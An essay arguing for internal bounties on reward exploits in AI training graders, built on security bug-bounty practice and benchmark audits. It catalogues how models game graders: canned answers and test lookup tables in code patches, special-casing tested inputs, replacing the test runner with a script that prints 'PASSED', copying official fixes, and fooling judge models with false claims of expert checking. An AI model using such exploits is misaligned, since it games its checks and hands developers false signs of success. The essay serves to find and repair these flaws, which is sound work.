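# Bug bounty programs as a model for internal bounties on reward exploits

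## Reward exploits, bug bounties and the case for joining them

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay for each valid report of a flaw in a system, under published rules. Software companies run bounties so that outside researchers report security flaws to them before an attacker exploits them. Companies that train AI models have a comparable problem internally. Much of that training is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and the training process adjusts the model based on the scores. A faulty grader gives full marks to work that does not do the task. One remedy would be to pay the company's own engineers and contractors for each such fault they find.

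No company appears to have published an account of an internal bounty program for reward exploits, so the case for one relies on related evidence from security bounties, audits of benchmarks for coding models, and studies of model training. Most of the evidence on paying for reports comes from security programs, which don't involve graders, while the benchmark audits examined graders without offering bounties.

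### From an attempt to a reward

A training environment consists of a task, the setting in which a model attempts it, and the grader that scores the attempt. The grader, which many papers call a verifier, can be a set of tests, a program that compares figures, or a second model that applies a rubric. Barber and Denain, who gathered the views of 18 people at AI labs and environment startups for a newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI, describe the training loop. The model acts (it runs code, searches documents, clicks buttons), the grader scores the result, and the training algorithm uses the scored attempts to adjust the model's weights, making high-scoring strategies more likely.

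One real coding task comes from Django, a Python framework for building websites. In Django's bug tracker, Hunwicks reported in *HttpResponse doesn't handle memoryview objects* that when a page's content arrived from a database as a memoryview, a Python object that points to bytes in memory without copying them, Django produced `<memory at 0x7fcc47ab2648>` instead of the text "My Content". *Fixed #30294 -- Allowed HttpResponse to accept memoryview content* changed one line of non-test code so that Django converts a memoryview to plain bytes. It also added a test that builds a response from a memoryview holding the word "memoryview" and checks that the content equals that word.

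SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark made from real repairs of this kind, includes the episode as a task called django-11133. The model gets the issue and the code from before the repair and writes a patch, and the grader then runs the tests. Training tasks often have the same form. *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard reward for them as all or nothing, so a patch earns it only by passing every test.

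The test for django-11133 accepts a correct patch, but it also accepts one that returns the bytes "memoryview" for every memoryview, because the test uses no other value. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) obtained the incorrect patch from an automated attacker, a language model instructed to find wrong solutions that pass the tests. A site using this patch would show visitors the word "memoryview" instead of any content passed as a memoryview.

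The second patch is a reward exploit, a way to get a passing score from a grader without doing the task. An attacker told to cheat sometimes solves the problem instead, so Rajan checked for honest passes by running the patch and the reference solution on further inputs and comparing the results. The reference solution is one known to be correct, which coding papers call the gold patch. This check can miss some exploits. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, mentions agents on SWE-bench Verified that searched a repository's history and found information about its future state. An agent that copied the official repair from there would match the reference solution on every input without having done the task. Graders can also make the opposite error, called a false rejection, by failing correct work.

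What does training do with the wrong patch? A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization or GRPO, compares several attempts at the same task. In its original form it takes each attempt's reward $r_i$, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

The result determines how much more or less likely the update makes that attempt. Suppose the model makes 64 attempts at django-11133 and one passes. The average reward is 1/64, the passing attempt gets about +7.9, and each of the 63 failures gets about −0.13. If the one pass is the patch with the canned answer, the update pushes the model hard toward writing expected answers into code. It also pushes the model slightly away from every other attempt, including patches that were nearly right. If some honest patches pass as well, they get the same positive number as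 the exploit.

Ordinary screening can miss exploits. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees want a task to have at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts, since a task with no successes provides no signal. A task whose only successes are exploits meets that requirement and appears usefully hard.

The resulting behavior is usually called reward hacking, which NIST describes as models converging on unintended solutions that provide a high reward. In the attempts used to fine-tune one open coding model, Rajan found a patch that treated the exact path the test checks as a special case. A missed exploit may also do harm beyond the task it affects. Rajan cites MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), among others, for the finding that reward hacking learned in production coding environments generalizes to broader misalignment, meaning conduct at odds with what the developers want.

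### The life of a bounty report

In October 1995, Netscape announced a "Bugs Bounty" for test versions of its Navigator 2.0 browser. A spokesperson told Newsbytes that, as far as the company could determine, it was the first contest of its kind (*Netscape Offers Rewards To "Bug Catchers"*, 1995). *Bugs Bounty* (1995), a satirical mailing-list post, quotes the rules. Netscape would pay $1,000 for a security bug that it judged severe, that nobody had found before, and that it could reproduce. Mozilla (2004), Netscape's successor in browsers, later offered $500 for each critical security bug.

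Bug bounty programs still use those three conditions (severe, new, reproducible) to judge reports. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google's Vulnerability Rewards Program handles a report. The program paid 632 researchers from 68 countries in 2023.

A bug bounty program starts with its rules. Google publishes a table of maximum rewards, sorted by how much damage a flaw could do and by its type, such as running code remotely or getting unrestricted access to a database. The program's scope defines which systems and flaws qualify. A researcher who finds a flaw in scope submits a report.

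Google's security engineers then triage the report, deciding whether it is valid, new and serious, and who must repair the flaw. Most reports end at this stage with no confirmed bugs. A good one may produce several, which the engineers pass to the relevant product teams.

The reviewers also look for duplicates, which are valid reports of a flaw that someone has already reported. They treat two bugs as duplicates when both come from the same underlying problem, or root cause. Under Netscape's rules, only the first person to report a bug could win, and under the same principle, whether two reports share a root cause can affect who gets paid.

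The published table sets only the maximum payout for an accepted report. Google's reviewers decide the actual amount, raising or lowering it according to how exploitable the flaw is, what limits an attack would face, and how well the researcher wrote the report. The researcher's role ends there, but the flaw stays open until the product team repairs it.

A report on django-11133 could go through the same stages, and checking it would be unusually easy. The finder would attach the canned-answer patch, the log that shows it passing, and one input ("My Content") on which it and the reference solution disagree. A reviewer could run both in minutes. If a colleague then sent in a differently written patch that also returned the canned word, the root cause would be the same, a single test with a single value. Other root causes affect many more tasks. If a company leaves future versions of the code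 in its repositories, every task it built that way can be exploited, and one person might report the flaw once while another reports it task by task.

### A company with 1,000 tasks

A hypothetical company, whose figures here are invented, trains a model on 1,000 coding tasks like django-11133. Each task has its own tests but uses one of five shared graders, which applies the model's patch, runs the tests and turns the results into a reward. If the tasks split evenly, each grader serves 200 of them. The company has 30 engineers, who maintain the graders and run the training, and 100 contractors, who write tasks and tests.

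Most of the prices that Barber and Denain heard were between $200 and $2,000 per task, and they relay an estimate by the environment company Mechanize that training uses about $2,400 of computing per task. At those rates, the 1,000 tasks would cost between $200,000 and $2 million to buy and about $2.4 million to train on. If a task teaches the wrong lesson, the buyer wastes the money spent on training as well as the purchase price.

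Now the company announces that it will pay any of these 130 people who reports a reward exploit. This is an internal bounty, open only to an organization's own employees and contractors. Keeping it internal is practical because outsiders don't have access to the graders, and because labs build environments in-house partly to keep their training priorities confidential, according to Barber and Denain. The field already uses the word "bounty" for payments to build environments rather than to find exploits in them. Prime Intellect, which runs a public hub for training environments, pays such bounties to contributors whose environments it accepts.

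An important difference from Google's program is that people who report flaws under an internal bounty on reward exploits may have helped create them, whereas security researchers who report flaws to Google normally did not. The contractor who finds a weak test in a task may have written that test, and the engineer who finds a hole in a shared grader may be the person whose job was to prevent it.

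### The argument in five premises

The case for the company's bounty needs all of the following to be true, at least roughly. The later sections test each premise.

1. Graders contain exploits that existing checks miss.
2. Pay draws skilled effort to the exploits that matter.
3. Reports cost less to check than they are worth.
4. Pay does not lead insiders to plant, hoard or neglect flaws.
5. Accepted reports lead to repairs that work.

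The first premise needs scrutiny, because a bounty is worth having only if the company's people (with whatever tools they use) find exploits that the company would not have found by running an attacker itself. Interviewees told Barber and Denain that resistance to reward hacking was their most important measure of quality, and one founder said that checking for it takes "many many iterations". Careful work does leave exploits behind. Rajan's attacker, a language model, found them in 23 of 100 sampled tasks from a benchmark whose maintainers had just spent 404 engineer-hours on repairs. But language models are cheap to run, and Rajan's first attack, on 50 tasks, cost $1.43 in fees. Barber and Denain add that models have become better at not reward hacking over the past year, which may lower the stakes somewhat, although the labs still rank the problem first.

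Security evidence bears most directly on the second premise, since Wang and colleagues found that Google received more high-value bugs after it raised its rewards. It is much less clear whether salaried engineers respond as freelancers do. The freelancers who report bugs to Google choose their own hours and targets, whereas the 30 engineers have other duties and a manager who sets them. Paying the same for any exploit could also steer effort toward minor ones, because a contractor can earn more from a string of weak tests, each affecting one task, than from a week spent on a shared grader that affects 200.

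A little arithmetic sharpens the third premise. Let $q$ be the share of reports that turn out to be valid and new, $c$ the cost of checking any report, $P$ the payout, and $V$ what an accepted report is worth to the company once it has paid for the repair. The bounty gains on average only if

$$V > P + \frac{c}{q}$$

When one report in ten is good, the program has to check ten reports for each one it accepts. The cost of checking a report, $c$, should be low for grader exploits that a reviewer can confirm by running code, and higher where the grader is a judging model and people can disagree about whether its grade is wrong. AI tools for writing bug reports spread in 2025, and the volume of reports they produce tends to lower $q$, the share that are good.

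The fourth premise covers three temptations. A contractor could plant a flaw by deliberately writing a weak test and having a friend report it. An engineer who notices a hole in a shared grader could keep it secret until the company raises the bounty, while the model goes on training against the flawed grader. Perhaps the most likely temptation is neglect. People who used to mention a problem in passing, or fix it on the spot, might leave it for whoever wants to claim the money. Barber and Denain's interviewees already describe motivating contractors and checking their work as the hard part of building environments, so the company would be adding the bounty to a quality control system that is already under strain.

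The difficulty of repairing django-11133 shows why the fifth premise can't be taken for granted. Adding a second test with the value "My Content" would stop the single canned answer, but a patch with a table of two canned answers would pass both tests. Rajan found a larger version of this exploit in a patch that was meant to rewrite database queries but was really a 16-entry table of the queries in the tests. The company could have the test draw a random value each time, but in the training data Rajan also found a patch that recognized the random seeds its test used and looked up the answers in a table it had prepared. A repair has to block the whole family of exploits behind a report. It must also accept the reference solution, or the company will have paid to replace an exploit with a false rejection.

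## Which flaws a bounty should pay for

A bounty needs a definition of an exploit that finders can check their work against before submitting and reviewers can apply quickly. "A way to get a passing score without doing the task" describes an exploit but doesn't establish how to show that a solution failed to do the task.

By Rajan's test, a passing patch is an exploit only if it behaves differently from the reference solution. A program first compares each patch's changed lines with those of the reference solution, ignoring details such as whitespace and comments, and discards patches that match. For each remaining patch, a language model writes a script that calls the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs. The script runs twice on the reference solution, to drop inputs whose results vary between runs, and once on the suspect patch.

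Passing the tests is weak evidence of an exploit unless the patch is also compared with the reference solution. In one experiment, Rajan showed an attacker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, each task's issue and tests but withheld the reference solution, and asked for wrong patches that would pass. Over three runs, 91 patches passed, and 28 of them (31%) were equivalent to the reference solution. The attacker had titled one of its patches "minimal true fix". When the prompt included the start of the reference solution, labeled as the fix to avoid, the figure fell to 6 of 141 (4%). Rajan attributes the matches to small repairs, for which the shortest passing patch is the correct one, though the model may also have memorized these public tasks. Under the first prompt, a company that paid for every passing patch would have paid for a correct solution almost a third of the time, perhaps to a contractor who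 submitted it in good faith.

Besides the canned answer, an earlier attacker wrote two more passing patches for django-11133, the task about memoryview content. One uses a different Python method to produce the same bytes as the official fix, so it is correct and should earn nothing. The other decodes the content as text and encodes it again, which works for "My Content" but crashes on binary data that isn't valid text.

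A programmer could write that last patch by mistake, but it should still qualify, because training rewards it just as it rewards the canned answer. Studies of model behavior need a different rule. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of engineering tasks, counts an exploit attempt only when the agent's commands show its purpose, and it includes attempts that the agent reversed or the system blocked. A bounty on graders should ignore purpose and pay only when the grader gives a passing score.

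The main definition can then be stated precisely. Let $X$ be the inputs that a task's instruction covers, and $A(x)$ the set of results it allows for input $x$. A submission $s$ is a payable exploit of grader $G$ if

$$G(s) = \text{pass} \quad \text{and} \quad s(x) \notin A(x) \ \text{ for some } x \in X$$

The reference solution $r$ helps prove this, because a reviewer can run both on the same $x$ and confirm that $r(x)$ is allowed. $A(x)$ is a set because an instruction often allows more than one result.

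### Testing the definition on hard cases

A solution can differ from the reference and still be right. Rajan ran 873 patches from the training data of an open coding model against their reference solutions, and 530 of them (61%) behaved differently on some input. Of those, 169 differed on inputs that the issue described. A language model reviewed the 169 and judged 60 wrong, 91 harmless (differences in ordering or formatting, for example) and 18 unclear. A bounty for any difference would therefore pay for many harmless ones. The review is uncertain, since a second model marked 32 more of the patches as wrong.

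Paying only for failures on inputs that the issue names would be too strict. For a task in astropy, a Python library for astronomers, one attacker patch copied documentation correctly only for a property called "bar", the name used in the test. Rajan's script found errors only on inputs that the issue hadn't stated, but the instruction plainly covered properties with other names. This is special-casing, which *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) defines as tailoring behavior to known or guessable checks while failing the general task. Under the definition here, special-casing qualifies if the finder can produce an input that the instruction covers and the patch gets wrong. A patch that treats the tested input separately but handles all other inputs correctly does not qualify.

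The bounty should also pay when a submission passes by taking the answer from a source that the task forbids. A copy of the official repair behaves correctly on every input, so testing its behavior can't reveal the exploit. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a frontier model that copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks it had solved. With GitHub blocked, only 237 of those passes held up. For this kind of exploit, the proof is a record of the commands that retrieved the answer.

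When an instruction supports two readings and a submission satisfies one of them, the company should rewrite the instruction and pay no exploit bounty. In one of Dan and colleagues' tasks, two agents followed the instruction and reported an application's name as "Sample.app", but the test required "Sample" because the reference solution removed the ending, which the instruction didn't mention. Rajan found 15 cases in which a patch followed the issue more closely than the reference solution did. A reviewer who only compared those patches with the reference solution would have called them exploits. *OWE-Bench* similarly records ambiguous cases separately and leaves 11 borderline ones out of its count.

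The "Sample.app" failures are also false rejections. A bounty that paid only for exploits would bring in reports about graders that are too lenient, and the repairs would all make graders stricter. But false rejections are harder to prove, because one bad input proves an exploit, while the finder of a false rejection has to show that the rejected solution is right on every input the instruction covers. The company should collect these reports separately, with their own proof requirements and price. The finder would submit the rejected solution, the grader's log, and the sentence in the instruction that the grader contradicts.

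### Exploits that depend on hidden information

Some exploits work only for someone who has read the grader. Rajan's stronger attacker found exploits in an average of 57.8% of 49 coding tasks when it could see the tests and part of the reference solution, and in 32.0% when it could see only the tests. A model in training often sees neither the tests nor the solution. On Terminal-Bench 4.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks, Rajan's attacker exploited 2 of 62 tasks, both times after reading the code that checks the answer.

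Evidence from training suggests that an exploit's severity should depend partly on how easily a model reaches it. In the experiments in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), a judging model was the only source of reward. To check their method, the researchers built a judge that accepted every answer that lacked the usual box around it. Exploitation began at step 150, after the judge had accepted about 300 such answers. A model that the researchers had not seeded with the habit of omitting the box produced only 5 of these answers in 76,800 samples, and exploitation never became common. This suggests that a flaw can remain harmless for a long time if the model almost never stumbles on it, but one planted loophole in a small setting doesn't establish a safe threshold.

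A flaw in a shared grader has more chances to be exploited. If the hypothetical company makes 64 attempts at each task, an exploit that works on one task has 64 chances to appear in each pass through the data, while one that works on all 200 tasks behind a shared grader has 12,800.

The canned answer to django-11133 belongs near the bottom of the scale, because a model that can't see the test would have to guess the word "memoryview". A finder who reports it has still found a real flaw, since it gets past the same weak test as the patch that crashes on binary data. The company could pay more for the crashing patch, because a model could write it without seeing the test.

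### When a judging model gives the score

Many tasks, such as writing a report, have no reference behavior to compare. Instead, a judging model scores the response against a rubric, a written list of criteria. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) represents the judge's score for a response $y$ as

$$J(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + B(y) + \epsilon$$

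where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the response's real quality, $B$ is the effect of the judge's biases, and $\epsilon$ is noise. Examples of bias include favoring long responses and favoring responses that vouch for their own quality. Reward hacking occurs when training increases $B$ rather than the real quality.

Nobody can read $r_{\text{true}}$ off a response, but a bounty can avoid the need to. Suppose a finder submits two versions of a response that differ only in a sentence claiming that an expert has checked the work, when no expert has. If the real quality of the two is equal, any lasting difference in their scores comes from bias:

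$$\mathbb{E}[J(y')] - \mathbb{E}[J(y)] = B(y') - B(y)$$

Repeated grading reduces the noise. If a single score has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the judge scores each version 16 times, the standard error of the difference is about 0.035, and chance would be unlikely to produce a gap of 0.2. The false sentence makes the response slightly worse, if anything, so the finder doesn't need to win an argument about which version is better.

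Other flaws lie in the rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites evidence that models learn to meet a rubric's literal requirements while the overall quality of their work falls. To prove such a flaw, a finder would need reviewers who haven't seen the scores to agree that a high-scoring response is bad. These reports will take longer to check and cause more disagreement. Google excluded jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions), prompt injections (instructions hidden in material a model reads) and alignment issues from its bounty for AI products. It did not consider a bounty the right format for content problems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. A company starting an internal bounty could reasonably accept paired responses first and add reports that depend on judging quality only if reviewers agree on them.

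### How security programs write scope

Security bounty programs have already had to write rules that define which flaws they pay for. *The Rules of Engagement for Bug Bounty Programs* (Laszka, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) sorts the rules of 111 programs on HackerOne, a platform that hosts bounties for other organizations, into 12 categories. The rules covered which systems and flaws qualified, what a report had to contain, which actions were forbidden, who could take part, and when a finder could publish.

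Google's Vulnerability Reward Program pays up to $101,010 for a flaw that lets an attacker run code on a server in the most sensitive domains, and up to $10,000 in the more sensitive domains of acquired companies. The rules require a valid attack scenario, and reviewers judge the impact that a report demonstrates, not what the flaw might do in theory.

Exclusions save both sides from spending time on reports that won't earn anything. Google normally pays nothing for flaws that affect only out-of-date browsers, or for tricks that only log a user out. It also excludes newly acquired companies for six months so that its own staff can review them first. Laszka and colleagues found that some programs excluded denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a site with traffic, because the organizations already knew they were vulnerable.

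Conduct rules limit the harm researchers do while looking for flaws. Google tells researchers to test only their own accounts and to report a suspected flaw immediately, without exploring further to prove how bad it is. Many programs in the 2018 study banned or limited automated scanning, which can produce many false reports. Yahoo also barred its employees, its contingent workers, and their families and household members from collecting bounties. Laszka and colleagues suggest that such rules may reflect a fear of misaligned incentives. An internal bounty can't copy Yahoo's rule, because only employees and contingent workers could collect it.

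Bug bounty programs with longer rules tend to resolve more bugs, but this may be because large programs have more bugs to find and also write longer rules. Among the 77 programs with enough history, those with rules of more than 750 words resolved an average of 189 bugs a year, against 49 for those with fewer than 250 words. When Laszka and colleagues controlled for specific clauses and program features in a regression on 54 programs, the link with length almost disappeared. A clause on public disclosure was associated with about 60 more resolved bugs, and one on duplicate reports with about 47 more, though the evidence for the latter was weak. These correlations can't show that adding a clause leads people to find more bugs. At most, they support answering the questions finders are likely to ask over simply writing more.

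### What broad and narrow scope cost

A bounty with a narrow scope leaves out flaws that arise between systems. In Microsoft's *Evolving our approach to coordinated security research* (2025), Tom Gallagher, a vice president of engineering, announced that any critical flaw with a direct and demonstrable impact on the company's online services would qualify for a bounty, even if another company owned the faulty code. New services would be covered as soon as Microsoft released them. Gallagher reasoned that attackers don't care who owns the code and that flaws often appear where components meet.

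Graders have the same weakness. Dan and colleagues found that the original grading system for their benchmark ran the tests in the same container the agent had used. A scripted agent could get full marks without changing the task's code by replacing the Python program with a script that printed "PASSED". Other agents altered stored copies of outside software the tests relied on. A bounty limited to "errors in tests" would exclude both exploits, even though training would reward them like any other pass.

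A bounty with a broad scope takes up more of reviewers' time. Google's bounty for its open-source software covered any design or implementation issue causing a vulnerability that substantially affected the confidentiality or integrity of user data. According to Help Net Security's *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026), Google stopped accepting reports of vulnerabilities in the products themselves from October 1, 2026. The company blamed a rise in automated submissions, most of them invalid. Breadth wasn't the only problem, because AI had made reports easy to produce, but Google stopped the influx by removing a category from scope.

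In the running example, only 130 people can take part in the internal bounty, which limits the number of bad reports. Valid but minor reports could be the bigger burden. If the company's tasks were as weak as the 49 that Rajan attacked, a language model could find exploits in more than 500 of the 1,000, and employees could claim a payout for each. To avoid this, the company could borrow from Microsoft's approach and cover every component but require serious impact. It can also run an automated attacker first and exclude whatever it finds as known issues. It would need to log those findings with dates, or employees would suspect managers of calling flaws "known" to avoid paying.

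### A scope rule for the company with 1,000 tasks

Severity should reflect how many tasks an exploit affects and how easily the model could reach it. *Incident-Arena* (2026), a benchmark on repairing system failures, instead uses tiers based on what an agent did and how sure a judging model is. The judge gives each attempt a suspicion score from 0 to 1, where 0.3 marks an attempt to cheat and 0.85 marks an exploit, and an exploit is successful if it also earns the reward. A trick on one task would therefore rank the same as control of a shared grader. Control of a grader is a real possibility, since an agent in an earlier version of the benchmark found a way to run its own code on the grading machine.

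For the hypothetical company, the tiers could look like this:

| Tier | Reach of the exploit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Every task on a shared grader, with no attempt at the work | Replacing Python with a script that prints "PASSED" |
| High | Many tasks with a common defect | Copying the official repair from future versions of the code left in the repositories |
| Medium | One task, using only what the model can see | The django-11133 patch that crashes on binary data |
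| Low | One task, using hidden tests or grader code | The django-11133 patch that returns "memoryview" |

The rest of the rule could be short:

1. The company pays for a submission that passes a grader now in use and either gives a result the instruction rules out, on an input it covers, or takes the answer from a forbidden source. Everything that affects the score is in scope, including containers and outside software.
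2. The company does not pay for flaws already in its dated log of known issues, for ambiguous instructions, or for attempts that the grader rejects. New tasks become eligible once the automated attacker has run on them. False rejections have a separate form and price.
3. A report includes the submission, logs of three passing runs from a clean start, and the sentence in the instruction that the submission violates. It also includes an input on which the submission fails and the reference solution succeeds, or the commands that retrieved a forbidden answer.
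4. Finders state whether they had seen the tests, the grader's code or the reference solution. They test exploits only on a separate copy of the environment, never in a live training run, and report a suspected Critical flaw immediately, even if the proof is incomplete.
5. Reports stay in a restricted system that no training dataset draws on.

The proof requirements resemble the advice in *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation. It recommends that a report on reward hacking state the number of independent runs, whether the model could inspect the tests or scoring code, how the researchers decided what counted as reward hacking, and whether the behavior persists after they close the loophole. The finder can supply the first two. The company has to decide in advance what counts, and it can't check for persistence until it has closed the loophole.

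Here, unlike in security, the purpose of confidentiality is to keep later models from learning the reported exploits. A bounty report contains a working exploit and an explanation of why it works, and companies may train models on internal code and documents, including reports stored in ordinary repositories. No published case of a model learning an exploit this way has turned up, so the risk is an inference, though Dan and colleagues note that models may have memorized popular repositories and their fixes. The company can reduce the risk with little effort by keeping reports out of general repositories and chat channels, and by putting a unique string in each one so that engineers can search training data for leaks. The same precautions have to cover the automated attacker's logs, which contain many more exploits than people will report.

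Secrecy also makes it harder for the contractors who write tasks to learn from past mistakes. Google's *Expanding Transparency* describes a policy of publishing reports so that other researchers can learn from them. The policy covers reports that are submitted on or after December 1, 2026 and earn at least $10,000, and Google will wait at least 30 days after the repair before publishing them. The hypothetical company could give its contractors a short description of each repaired weakness, such as "the test used only one value", and keep the working patch in the restricted system.

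## What a bounty finds and what it leaves unfound

Under its scope rule, the company pays only for exploits that its automated attacker missed. The first premise therefore depends on how many exploits remain after such an attack, and on whether people would find them. No company appears to have measured this on its own training tasks, but researchers have attacked public task sets, some of which developers also use for training.

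### How many exploits the audits found

The share of tasks in which exploits are found depends heavily on which model is attacking, so a low rate can mean that the tests are good or that the attacker is weak. Rajan ran two language models on the same 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified with the same prompt. Claude Sonnet 4 found exploits in 11 tasks (22.4%). The stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 found them in 28, 29 and 28 tasks over three runs, an average of 57.8%. Its three runs together covered 35 tasks, so each run missed six or seven tasks in which another run found exploits.

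Fewer of these exploits would qualify for a payout. On average, only 21.8% of tasks had a patch from the stronger attacker that differed from the reference solution on an input stated in the issue. The scope rule also covers some unstated inputs, so the payable share probably lies between 21.8% and 57.8%. The tasks come from only 2 of the benchmark's 12 repositories.

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a wider search. The researchers gave three models 1,860 command-line tasks and told them to look for shortcuts that would pass the grader without solving the task. The models couldn't read the grader's code but still exploited 409 tasks (22%), including 47 of the 89 in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark. A language model decided which passes were exploits, and when the researchers checked the first 49 exploited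 tasks by hand, they found no false alarms. The total of 409 isn't exact. Rajan cites an earlier dataset with the same number of recorded exploit attempts, 3,632, but only 331 exploitable tasks. The counts may differ because they treat overlapping task sets differently.

Many of the tasks had more than one exploit. In one, the agent had to set up a virtual display that reported three screen resolutions. Agents passed by installing empty packages under the right names, starting a dummy process that looked like the display server, or replacing the program that lists resolutions with a script that printed the three expected lines. A company that blocked only the first exploit reported would leave the other two open.

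Some newer benchmarks are much harder to exploit. Rajan's attacker succeeded on 9 of 112 tasks in DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, and on 1 of 67 in Terminal-Bench-Science, whose graders check scientific results such as fitted parameters. An agent given an hour per task and told to try at least three kinds of attack did not get past any of the 61 science graders it faced. If the company's graders were that good, it seems a bounty would find little.

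But Rajan also tried a different method on 40 of the science tasks. A program took the reference solution's correct outputs, damaged them in known ways (scaling them, adding noise, shuffling rows) and ran the results through the graders. Five graders accepted clearly wrong output, and the one-shot attacks had missed all five. One of these graders gave full marks to a table in which every optimum location was "not a number", because the grader checked only the number of rows and the minimum value.

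An exploit can also exist without models using it. Of 1,344 passing patches from five top-scoring models on DeepSWE, Rajan's reviews confirmed only 12 (0.9%) as wrong. The shares were somewhat higher among passing attempts that developers released for training, at 5.4% in a set called R2E-Gym and 2.3% in a sample from NVIDIA, compared with the 6.9% Rajan had found in the first set. Language models made all these judgments, and Rajan treats the counts as lower bounds. Still, exploitable tasks seem far more common than exploited ones, so the number of bounty reports would overstate the immediate harm to training. The gap could narrow during reinforcement learning, since each rewarded exploit makes the next one more likely.

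### What another searcher adds

Rajan's two methods found different flaws in the same graders. A bounty similarly depends on searchers trying different things, because ten who all try the same things will find little more than one would. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) tested this in security, using data on rewards from 35 public HackerOne programs up to February 2016.

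They found that a searcher who stays with one program soon does worse. Let $k$ number a searcher's finds in a program. The frequency $P_k$ of reaching the $k$th find fell as about $k^{-1.85}$, while the searcher's total reward $R_k$ grew as about $k^{1.40}$. The expected payoff is the product:

$$U_k = P_k R_k \sim k^{-1.85} \cdot k^{1.40} = k^{-0.45}$$

Within a single program, the expected payoff at a searcher's tenth find is about a third of that at the first. When Maillart and colleagues pooled each searcher's finds across all programs, the payoff rose slightly, as about $k^{0.19}$ for the $k$-th find. Searchers therefore have good reason to move on to another program.

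New searchers help more than additional effort from existing ones. The number of bugs found in a program grew as about $h^{1.10}$, where $h$ is the number of searchers, so a program with twice as many searchers had about 2.1 times as many bugs found. Maillart and colleagues connect this to an older theory of software testing, in which each tester's skills and habits lead them to try inputs that others wouldn't. Causation may partly run the other way, since a program with many bugs probably attracts more searchers.

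Across the 35 programs, the rate of finds also fell after launch, as about $1/t^{0.4}$, where $t$ is the time since the program began. By that curve, the tenth week brings about 40% as many finds as the first, and the last week of the first year about 21%. The curve describes a typical program, but some differed. Twitter's finds stayed almost constant, and those of VKontakte, a Russian social network, peaked months after launch.

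Reports to a bounty program may fall because researchers are leaving, so a decline doesn't show that the program is running out of bugs. In a regression on monthly reports, each new program launched in a month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing program. An engineer at the hypothetical company has no other bounty to switch to, but a deadline could also draw them away from looking for exploits.

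The company would probably get an early rush of reports but no newcomers later, because only 130 people can take part and those who are interested will have looked at the graders within weeks. Maillart and colleagues expect private programs to face harder problems than public ones, because selecting participants is costly and reduces the pool. They recommend recruiting new people over retaining past performers, and drawing attention to major changes in the software. The company could apply this by having contractors attack types of tasks they don't normally write, and by relaunching the bounty whenever an engineer changes a shared grader.

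The security pattern may fit some graders better than others. Each of the 1,000 tasks has its own tests, so a contractor who has exhausted one task can move to the next, as HackerOne's searchers move between programs. The five shared graders are more like a single program that everyone has already searched, so each person's returns should fall quickly there. Nobody has measured either effect in graders.

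### The Humanity's Last Exam bounty

The closest published precedent concerns an exam for AI models rather than a training environment. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) consists of 2,500 difficult questions with multiple-choice or short answers that a program can grade against the official ones. If an official answer is wrong, the program rejects correct answers and gives credit to any model that makes the same mistake.

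Scale AI, a data company, built the exam with the Center for AI Safety, a research organization. They offered $5,000 for each of the top 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, a total of $500,000. They selected 13,000 of more than 70,000 trial questions for expert review, and the first public release contained 3,000. They then offered a separate bounty, which closed on March 21, 2025, for finding errors in the questions.

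The terms of that bounty closely followed those of security programs and referred to errors as "vulnerabilities". They covered major errors that affected the quality of a question or its answer, but not typos. Finders had to submit reports through a private form, with enough detail for the organizers to understand and reproduce the problem. Anyone who posted an error publicly lost eligibility. When two people reported the same error, the earlier report had priority. The organizers promised to publish a list of the reports under review and those that qualified, and to pay rewards within 30 days of validating a report.

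Two of the terms make the program a poor guide to an internal bounty. The organizers barred their own employees, contractors and affiliates from taking part, but an internal bounty would pay only those people. The organizers also had full discretion over the amounts and could refuse a reward however serious the error, so a searcher deciding whether to spend a day on a chemistry question couldn't know what a valid report would earn.

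Errors remained after the bounty closed. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, checked the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions with one of its agents and independent experts. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that peer-reviewed literature directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, and that the other 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* puts the share of incorrect or misleading answers at about 29%.

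The exam's makers later checked a health-focused subset and found an error rate of 18%. The rate rose to 25% when a single dissenting expert was enough to count against a question, so part of the disagreement with FutureHouse comes from the standard of proof. Neither review gives an error rate for all 2,500 questions. FutureHouse's 321 questions make up about 13% of the exam, and the rate could be quite different in mathematics, where an expert can often check an answer by deriving it.

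These figures don't include the error rate from before the bounty opened, so they can't show that it failed. The bounty may have removed many errors or very few. The figures do show that part of an exam can still have a high error rate after its makers have publicly offered to pay for errors.

Ríos traces the problem to the organizers' requirement that leading models fail each question. A question with a wrong official answer passes that screen whenever the models answer it correctly. According to The Decoder, the expert reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to fully check its accuracy. A company applies a similar screen when it keeps the training tasks its model rarely passes, which tends to retain tasks whose graders reject correct work.

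### Paying for finds and paying for coverage

A bounty pays people who find errors, but not people who spend an hour confirming that an answer is right. A question that nobody has reported may have passed checks by five experts, or nobody may have opened it. Finders also have good reason to look for the errors that are easiest to prove, which may not be the ones that do the most damage.

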